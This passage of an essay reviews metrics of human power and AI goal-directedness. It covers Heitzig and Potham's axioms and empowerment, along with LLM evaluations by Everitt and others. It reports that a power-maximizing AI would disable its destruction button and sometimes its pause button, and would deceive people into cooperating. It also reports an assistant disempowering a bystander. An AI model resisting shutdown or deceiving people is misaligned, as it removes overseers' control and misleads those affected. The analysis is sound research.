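- **Upper bound.** It is 1 if the person has already attained the goal and less than 1 otherwise.
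- **Recursion.** Until then, it depends only on how capable the person is likely to be at the next step.
- **Continuity and monotonicity.** That dependence is continuous and strictly increasing.
- **Independence.** If two situations lead to the same next state with the same probability, capability in that state doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.

Heitzig and Potham prove that capability must then equal F(average of f(C′)), where C′ is capability at the next step and f and F are increasing functions. The proof uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard derivation of expected utility.

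The axioms don't determine f and F, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest workable pair: f leaves its input unchanged, and F multiplies by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Capability is then the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. They say that the axioms needed to avoid this choice would be hard to defend or would require complicated notation.

The choice changes the capability values. Suppose f squares its input and F takes the square root before discounting. Ignoring delay, a goal with probability 0.5 then has a capability of 0.71 instead of 0.5. This version also satisfies all six axioms.

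### One person's power

The next seven axioms combine a person's capabilities for different goals:

- **Neutrality.** Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- **Monotonicity.** Power is continuous and rises with each capability.
- **Independence.** If two situations give the same capability for some goal, that goal doesn't affect how they compare.
- **Unreachable goals.** Adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.
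- **Reliability preference.** Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
- **Delay invariance.** Multiplying every capability by the same discount doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher.
- **Composition additivity.** Power over two unrelated situations is the sum of the power over each.

By a theorem of Gerard Debreu, the first three axioms make power an increasing function of a sum, Σ f(C), with one term for each goal. (This f is unrelated to the one above.) The axiom about unreachable goals sets f(0) to 0, and reliability preference makes f strictly convex, so it rises more and more steeply.

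Delay invariance is meant to narrow f to a power function. For example, x + x² is convex but violates delay invariance. It gives 2 for one certain goal and 1.92 for two goals with capabilities of 0.6, so the certain goal ranks higher. If a long delay multiplies every capability by 0.1, the scores become 0.11 and 0.127, and the ranking flips. With f(x) = x^ζ, a common discount multiplies both sums by the same number, so the ranking can't change. Reliability preference requires ζ > 1.

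Additivity then supplies a logarithm, much as it did for the number of equally good options, because the sums for independent situations multiply. The result, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

The axioms don't determine how far above 1 the exponent ζ should be. Suppose a person could be in either of two situations, and in both they have already attained one goal. In the first, they can also attain either of two other goals with certainty. In the second, they can also attain any of six other goals with probability 0.5. The table gives the sums, ignoring delay.

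| Exponent ζ | Two certain goals | Six goals at probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 6 × 0.25 = 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 6 × 0.44 = 3.6 |

The ranking reverses at a ζ of about 1.58. Whether an AI provides two reliable trains or six buses that each run half the time would therefore depend on ζ, whose value the axioms don't fix.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. A person who can choose among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If chance picks the outcome instead, whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. It is hard to see why having chance decide should be exactly as bad as having full control is good. Fixing ζ at 2 also doesn't settle the ranking, because with the square-root version of capability, the six uncertain goals would score 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 and beat the two certain ones again.

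The exponent ζ also affects how many options an AI would offer someone who makes mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the person picks the option they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β is the rationality parameter. Power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 2, the AI would offer 6 options if ζ is 2 and 32 if ζ is 1.2. The person would get the option they wanted 60% of the time with 6 options and 19% of the time with 32.

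### Two gaps in the proof

Heitzig and Potham also assume that in every state of the world, the person has already attained at least one possible goal. This coverage condition keeps power from falling below zero, but it also means that the delay invariance axiom, as stated, excludes nothing. The axiom applies only when a delay has lowered every capability by the same factor, which can't happen because a goal already attained always has a capability of 1.

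This problem is easy to fix. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), requires only that every course of events eventually fulfils at least one goal. All the goals can then lie in the future, where a delay can affect them equally. The drawback is that power can then be negative.

Additivity is harder to justify. The proof multiplies the capabilities for separate goals to get the capability for achieving them jointly, as one multiplies the probabilities of independent events. This doesn't work when capabilities are discounted for delay and the person can pursue both goals at once. Suppose a lamp and a radio each take one step to switch on, and the discount is 0.9 per step. Each goal then has a capability of 0.9. The person can switch both on in the same step, so the joint goal also has a capability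 of 0.9, rather than the 0.81 that multiplying gives.

Replacing the logarithm with another function wouldn't help. Suppose Carla can choose between two distant outcomes that each contribute 0.6 to her sum, and David can choose among three more distant outcomes that each contribute 0.4. Both sums are 1.2, so they have equal power. Now suppose each of them faces two unrelated copies of their situation at once. A pair of outcomes arrives as soon as a single one would, so the delay reduces its contribution only once. Carla has four pairs that contribute 0.6 each, for a sum of 2.4, and David has nine that contribute 0.4 each, for a sum of 3.6. Additivity requires their power to be equal again, but David must have more because a larger sum means more power. If the contributions were below 1 because of chance instead of delay, they would multiply within each pair, so both sums would be 1.44 and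 the conflict would disappear.

Therefore, only outcomes that take no time can satisfy additivity exactly. The logarithm is still a reasonable unit, and using it doesn't change how one person's situations rank. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose it without an additivity axiom and called the choice "somewhat arbitrary", which seems the more accurate description.

### Comparison with empowerment

The best-known alternative is an older measure called empowerment. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that any animal or robot could usefully try to increase. One of their examples was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players discovered the value of having many available moves. They defined empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, which is the greatest mutual information between the two that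 any way of choosing the actions can achieve. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts this measure to train assistants that write the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the important decisions to the user.

Suppose a person has two buttons, each meant to produce a different outcome, and the two outcomes are the only goals.

| How often each button works as intended | Empowerment (bits) | Power with ζ = 2 (bits) |
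|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 |
| 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | −1 |

In the last row the buttons make no difference, so empowerment is zero. The power metric is below zero because the outcome is also unpredictable. But Heitzig and Potham prove that their metric is never below empowerment in one-step choices like this one if ζ = 1 and the person makes no mistakes. They prefer their metric because it refers to goals and can allow for human error. An AI that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as possible, no matter how confusing they became.

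Adding a copy of an existing action doesn't change empowerment because, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, actions with the same effect on the sensors can be treated as a single action. Copied outcomes remain a problem for both measures. When outcomes are certain, the power metric is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals, so it has the same problem as measuring freedom by counting options. A choice between cars in four colours scores 2 bits, more than the 1.58 bits for a choice between a car, a train and a bicycle.

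Heitzig and Potham recognize that some goals come in many more variations than others. One of their suggestions is to count each state in the AI's world model as one goal. Whoever decides which details the model records, such as the colour of a car, then also decides which variations count as separate goals.

### Power across people

To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham first assume that the total depends only on each person's power, treats everyone alike, rises continuously with each person's power, and satisfies another independence axiom. They add delay invariance again, and additivity for the case of a single person. The remaining axioms are more distinctive:

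- **Disempowerment focus.** Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing.
- **Inequality aversion.** Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as in the Pigou–Dalton principle.
- **Limited trade-off.** No gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started with equal power.

They prove that the total must be

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number that the axioms leave open. Their proposition uses either inequality aversion or limited trade-off, but neither is necessary. Delay invariance leaves three kinds of function for a person's contribution: one that rises ever faster with power, one that rises in a straight line and one that levels off. An all-powerful person would add an infinite amount under the first two, so the disempowerment focus already excludes them. Anyone who accepts that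 axiom, which seems to concern only imaginary people, has therefore accepted inequality aversion as well.

The same axiom has the awkward consequence that adding people can lower the total. If adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, adding anyone with less power must lower it. With ξ = 1, one person who can attain 8 goals scores 3, while a hundred people who can each attain 512 goals score 2.4. Heitzig and Potham's examples all have a fixed population, and they say that population ethics problems are likely to arise in very large settings. A setting where an AI could influence how many people are born would be one example.

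The logarithm in individual power matters because the inequality axiom applies to bits. Suppose one person can attain 1,024 goals with certainty and another can attain 4, so they have 10 bits and 2 bits of power. Moving 4 bits from the first to the second leaves each with 64 goals. The axiom counts this as an improvement, although their combined number of attainable goals falls from 1,028 to 128. Someone who would accept a transfer of goals from the more powerful person to the less powerful one might well reject this transfer of bits.

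Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Suppose everyone can choose between two goals, and one person loses this last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people can make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, the value in their 2025 experiment, this protects the person against the gains of only one other person. If two others go from two goals to more than four each, the total rises. If a million others gain, less than two millionths of a bit each is enough to raise it. To protect one person's last choice against the gains of eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the total would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people. So the formula is strict when two people's interests conflict but gives an individual little protection against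 a crowd, where one would expect a right to matter most.

But an AI that ignores other people altogether can do harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one user's empowerment in small grids that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 56% of the grids, depending on the actions available to the assistants, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. When an assistant instead maximized the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in about half of the grids where it had previously fallen and didn't change significantly in the others, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and point out that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Heitzig and Potham's axioms replace the plain sum with one that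 favours the less powerful, which is another answer to the same moral question.

### Power over time and under uncertainty

Eight axioms, most of them standard in the economics of saving, govern how to combine the totals for successive moments. The impatience axiom requires earlier power to count for more, which produces a second discount factor. Under another disempowerment focus axiom, adding a final state in which everyone is all-powerful does not change the result.

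Heitzig and Potham conclude that three formulas remain. One adds up discounted power, another favours uneven power over time, and the last favours even power over time. They choose the last because they want the AI to avoid sacrificing one period for another. But one of their axioms already rules out the other two, since an all-powerful final state would add an infinite amount under either.

For uncertain futures, five axioms again leave three formulas, which are neutral towards risk, attracted to it or averse to it. Here the list gives no reason to choose one over the others. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion so that the AI tries to reduce uncertainty. The strength of the aversion is another free parameter, ρ, and only ρ = 1 lets one calculate long-term power step by step. It would be easy to choose that value for convenience, and so set how much risk the AI takes with people's power without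 considering the risk itself.

The AI is more likely to choose actions with higher long-term power but doesn't always choose the highest, which leaves some protection if the metric is wrong. Someone has to set the strength of this tendency, along with six other parameters: two discount factors, ζ, ξ, ρ, and the aversion to unevenness over time.

### What an AI would do with the metric

Heitzig and Potham work out the AI's behaviour in several small models. In one, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. If the AI acts at once, the person's capability of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.964, but asking a second time lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay, so the AI asks once. In their 2025 paper, the AI asked twice because the formula didn't discount the time taken by the final, successful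 round.

They also expect the AI to usually divide resources equally and to make binding commitments, since people can plan better when they know how it will react.

The prediction about switching the AI off is less reassuring. The AI will usually disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would end its help permanently. It will usually leave a pause button working, but not if it is very useful and expects people to pause it often. People who depend more on the system therefore have less freedom to pause it. In one numerical example, the AI's help raises a person's sum of capabilities from 90 to 100, and it leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects to be paused less than about one step in 11. By the same formula, if its help raised the sum from 50 to 100, the threshold would fall to about one step in 97.

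In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small simulated grid. A person stood behind a locked door, and the robot counted every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any reward for the person's actual goal.

This result is encouraging, but it provides almost no evidence for this metric over others. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes an order on which every reasonable measure of power agrees. One state ranks at least as high as another if the person can bring about from it every future they could bring about from the other. Unlocking a door adds futures and removes none. For a person who makes no mistakes, the metric therefore rises for every value of ζ, as does any other measure that respects the order. The experiment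 also couldn't test the axioms about inequality, because the grid had only one person in it.

### Which axioms are value choices

Continuity and recursion are technical axioms that make the metric tractable, and few people would object to either on moral grounds. Delay invariance is a consistency requirement, but it helps to exclude formulas that someone might prefer for moral reasons. Reliability preference, inequality aversion and impatience are value choices. The grid experiment uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so power a hundred steps ahead counts for 37% as much as power now. That may be suitable for a robot in a corridor, but it would need a moral argument if each step were a year and the people affected had not yet been born.

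Independence between goals looks technical but isn't. Like the independence axiom for menus, it rules out extra credit for variety.

Neutrality makes every possible goal count equally, so seeing a friend counts no more than owning a slightly different shade of carpet. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could weight goals by how likely people are to have them. Oberman regards their metric as the closest to his own, but he starts from different requirements. One is that a measure of power shouldn't depend on any distribution over goals. He measures what a person can guarantee under a given utility function, whatever an AI adviser tells them.

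Consequentialism may be the most important value choice on the list, because it values honesty only for its effects. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people can each cooperate or defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector is certain to attain their goal and the cooperator has a one-in-three chance. If both cooperate, each has a three-in-four chance, and if both defect, one in six. Each person does best by cooperating when they expect the other to defect. An AI that maximizes the metric would therefore lead both to believe, falsely, that the other will defect, so that both cooperate. Heitzig and Potham report this problem and suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about others' actions. The penalty would be an addition to the axioms, because under none of them is being deceived a loss of power.

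## Test the measure against evidence

Heitzig and Potham defend their metric with 36 axioms and very little experimental evidence, and most measures of agency are in a similar position. Even if only one formula satisfies a set of axioms, it may not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists have the same problem with properties that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is supposed to measure.

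Suppose a questionnaire is meant to measure anxiety. Its scores should agree with the results of a test that works differently, such as a heart-rate monitor (convergent validity). They shouldn't just reflect another property, such as how well people read (discriminant validity). They should also predict something new, such as who will avoid an exam (predictive validity).

A regulator also has to ask whether the measure improves a decision. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems will cause serious incidents, and the regulator can closely monitor only 20 systems. Choosing the 20 most capable systems catches 12 of the dangerous ones. If adding an agency score catches 15, the score is useful. If it still catches 12, the regulator can do without the score, however elegant its axioms. As with attribution methods, the regulator has to specify the decision before running the test.

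Many researchers skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, 35% with a comparison to another benchmark for a similar property, and 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Most came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues advise separately testing any skill that a task requires but isn't meant to measure. For instance, if answers have to be in a strict format, researchers should first check that the model can produce it.

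### Goal-directedness or capability?

Capability is the property most easily mistaken for agency. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a standard statistical method for extracting separate capabilities from benchmark scores often recovers little more than the model's size. An agency score could have the same fault. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that empowerment correlates strongly with task performance and presents this as support for the measure. The correlation supports using empowerment to estimate performance when the goal is unknown. But if empowerment is meant to reveal something that performance doesn't, a strong correlation is a reason to doubt the measure.

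Everitt and colleagues designed their experiments to separate an agent's capabilities from how fully it uses them. Their score compares what the agent achieves with the best it could do given its capabilities, so they needed to estimate those capabilities independently.

In the simplest task used by Everitt and colleagues, a language model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to 0.2 cm. In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues add the errors from this subtask to the true heights and simulate choosing the two blocks that look tallest. This estimates how well the model would do in the full task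 if it measured as carefully as it did in the subtask.

With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair is 17 cm. Suppose a model's errors in the subtask are small enough that it could build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

In the other three tasks, the model divides blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, it knows the heights and only has to state its answer. In another, it must also build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task is the same, except that the model must first measure the blocks. The subtasks test whether it can think of different arrangements, evaluate them, pick the best, and build an arrangement it is given.

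Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

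The score differed from performance. No model did the building task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built about as well there as in the subtask of building a given arrangement. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at that subtask, but they did no better than the others when building was part of the larger task, so they scored lower.

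The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also compared the goal-directedness score with two tests of persistence, which psychologists use as a sign of motivation. In one, a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild matched the goal-directedness ranking except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight tested.

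The other test counts how many measurements a model takes when estimating a height is its only task. The median count matched the ranking except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean matched much less closely because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. The median's agreement is more convincing because the calculation doesn't produce it automatically. Extra measurements in the subtask raise the estimate of what a model can do, which by itself lowers its goal-directedness score.

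Encouragement had a modest effect. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Performance rose with the first prompt and fell with the second, but even with encouragement the model stayed well below what its estimated capabilities allowed. These changes are what one would expect of a measure related to motivation, though the test covered only one model on one task.

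All the tests used blocks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tasks would be. Everitt and colleagues would ideally want hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. They also excluded runs that didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, which happened mainly with smaller models and may have raised those models' scores. Newer models have since replaced all eight, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with them. A repeat would need harder tasks, because every model that always builds the best possible tower would score 1, and the test couldn't distinguish between them.

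### Looking inside the model

A model might fail because it is wrong about its surroundings or because it pursues its goal weakly, and researchers often can't tell which from behaviour alone. Some therefore look at internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input.

In an early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define goal-directedness as the probability of getting a policy by picking a goal at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. They train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from each source, so if it assigns an 80% probability that a policy came from a goal, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 10,000 small random decision processes, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which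 the goal-directed ones did less often.

For language models, Xu and Rivera instead compared copies of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, using a training signal for either one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text or all of them. The one-token signal stood in for goals with rare rewards, which they expect to require more foresight. A classifier trained on the copies' activations also distinguished models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. This shows that the classifier detected how sparse the training signal was, but it doesn't establish whether a sparse signal makes a language model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish a ground truth.

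*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with probes, small classifiers used to read specific information from a model's activations. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate 300 grids ten times each. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

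A useless key did affect the model's behavior. The model always succeeded when it needed the key to open a door, but when there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained a probe to tell whether the model represented each square as a wall, open floor, the goal or its own position. The probe got about 70% to 76% of squares right. Even in the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers could then check whether a move that was wrong in the real grid would have been right on the map the probe had decoded.

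| Density of walls (1 is a full maze) | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, and a behavioural score could not have revealed it. But some matches would happen by chance, because in open areas two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, 87% to 83% on average, which would be odd if the decoded map accurately recorded what the model believed. The researchers suggest that the map loses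 information by assigning the model and the goal one square each. Allowing several candidate squares made the map match the model's moves better than the real grid did, but it also lets more moves count as right.

The researchers used another probe to try to decode the model's plan. It predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before the model had reasoned about the problem and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the next five moves correctly at most 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Evidence that the model uses the decoded information is weaker. When the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was elsewhere, the model's moves changed only if the activations were replaced in every layer at once.

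### Predicting behaviour elsewhere

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents the kind of predictive test that agency measures need, but for other tendencies, such as risk aversion. In the paper's model, a system succeeds when its tendency lies within a suitable range for the task. Suppose a system can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, $15, and a system can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. In the test, tendencies estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted better than either alone.

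Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, note that the improvement came from a tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions couldn't be answered from the passage provided. This doesn't show that every tendency helps on every benchmark. Their battery covers 28 tendencies, including conscientiousness and the need for achievement, but not goal-directedness.

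Any behavioural test is also limited in what it can predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works on the patients it sees. They ask whether it will make the same choice for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different models of the world fit everything the AI has observed.

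| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the extra drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the extra drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that relies on the first model will choose B for the new patients, and one that relies on the second will choose A. Only 40% of the patients seen so far had that blood pressure naturally, and the data don't show how the others would respond if a drug changed theirs. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has watched it choose many times still can't predict what it will do.

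An observer can sometimes predict the AI's choice. Suppose 90% of the patients already had that blood pressure, and B cured 80% of them while A cured 40%. Even if the other 10% responded to the drug in the worst way for B and the best way for A, B would cure at least 72% of all patients and A at most 46%, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for ruling out a choice, and prove that observing the AI in more environments tightens the limits. But an observer who knows only that something has changed, and not how, cannot rule out any choice.

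These results assume an AI that maximizes a known goal and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original setting. If its real goal is only correlated with the goal the observer assumes, the limits widen, and if there is no known connection, there are no limits. So a high MEG score in one environment can't guarantee what a system will do in another, however many observations went into it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) is more encouraging. It shows that one can work out an agent's model of the world from its policy and goal, but the goal is often what a safety researcher is trying to find out.

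### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have scored the same systems on several measures of agency. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates six AI systems on seven dimensions, both while they work on a task and while they are idle, but it uses only its own scale. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) applies six metrics to the same records of agents' behaviour and finds little agreement between them. That disagreement is desirable because the metrics are meant to detect different kinds of error, but it would be a problem if they were all meant to measure the same property.

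Some proposed criteria will almost certainly disagree. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to change its own rules for processing information in response to its past activity. A fixed-rule program that always finds the cheese gets the highest possible MEG in the mouse's task but isn't an agent by this criterion.

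A useful comparison would need more systems than Everitt and colleagues tested. With eight systems, two unrelated measures will have a correlation of at least 0.71, positive or negative, about one time in 20. With 25 systems, a correlation of about 0.40 or more is equally rare. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is a good precedent for the design. It compares models' answers about themselves with another questionnaire and with ratings of how they behave. It found a gap between self-reports and behavior, which is a reason not to measure goal-directedness by asking models about it.

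The researchers could use two unrelated sets of tasks, such as building with blocks and navigating grids, with a fixed list of actions in each. They would score every model by MEG, normalized return and the capability-conditioned measure, and record its size and its skill at each subtask. Including some simple systems whose workings are known, such as a random policy, a fixed script and an optimal planner, would help. Since MEG and normalized return always rank better-than-random policies identically within one task, the informative comparisons are across tasks. If MEG in the block tasks correlated at 0.5 with MEG in the grids but at 0.9 with skill at handling blocks, it would mostly measure that skill.

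Finally, the researchers would test whether the scores predict behaviour in a third set of tasks better than capability alone does. If several measures made useful but different predictions, it might be best to report them separately. *A Matter of Time* (2026) recommends this for its own metrics, which it describes as meaningful only as a profile.

### Does the definition have to come first?

One might object that testing a measure against evidence can't help until people agree on what agency is. If two measures disagree, researchers can't tell from the data which is right, and they can choose tests that a favourite measure will pass. Kagan and colleagues raise a related worry, that inferring agency only from behaviour makes behaviour the definition of agency.

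The objection isn't decisive, because researchers can start with a rough definition and revise it as they test. For example, Everitt and colleagues found that models measured blocks less carefully when the measuring was part of a larger task. Anyone who thinks this difference matters has a reason to want a measure that detects it, and so to give up the axiom that policies with the same expected utility in the same task get the same score.

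Definitions can also be used to correct tests. If a test simply counted measurements, a model stuck in a loop would look highly motivated. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is a fault in the test, because a model stuck in a loop isn't using its capabilities.

Testing a definition on a real device can also reveal a gap in it. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in their lowest class, for systems without memory, but put "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in the class above. A thermostat that switches at a single temperature needs no memory, but one that turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C does, because at 20 °C the right output depends on whether the heating is already on. The definition therefore has to distinguish the two.

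Rajcic and Søgaard would reply that such scores still indicate only how well a formal model fits a system. But only some models can predict what the system does next in addition to fitting the behaviour they were built on, and researchers can identify those models without first agreeing on what agency is.
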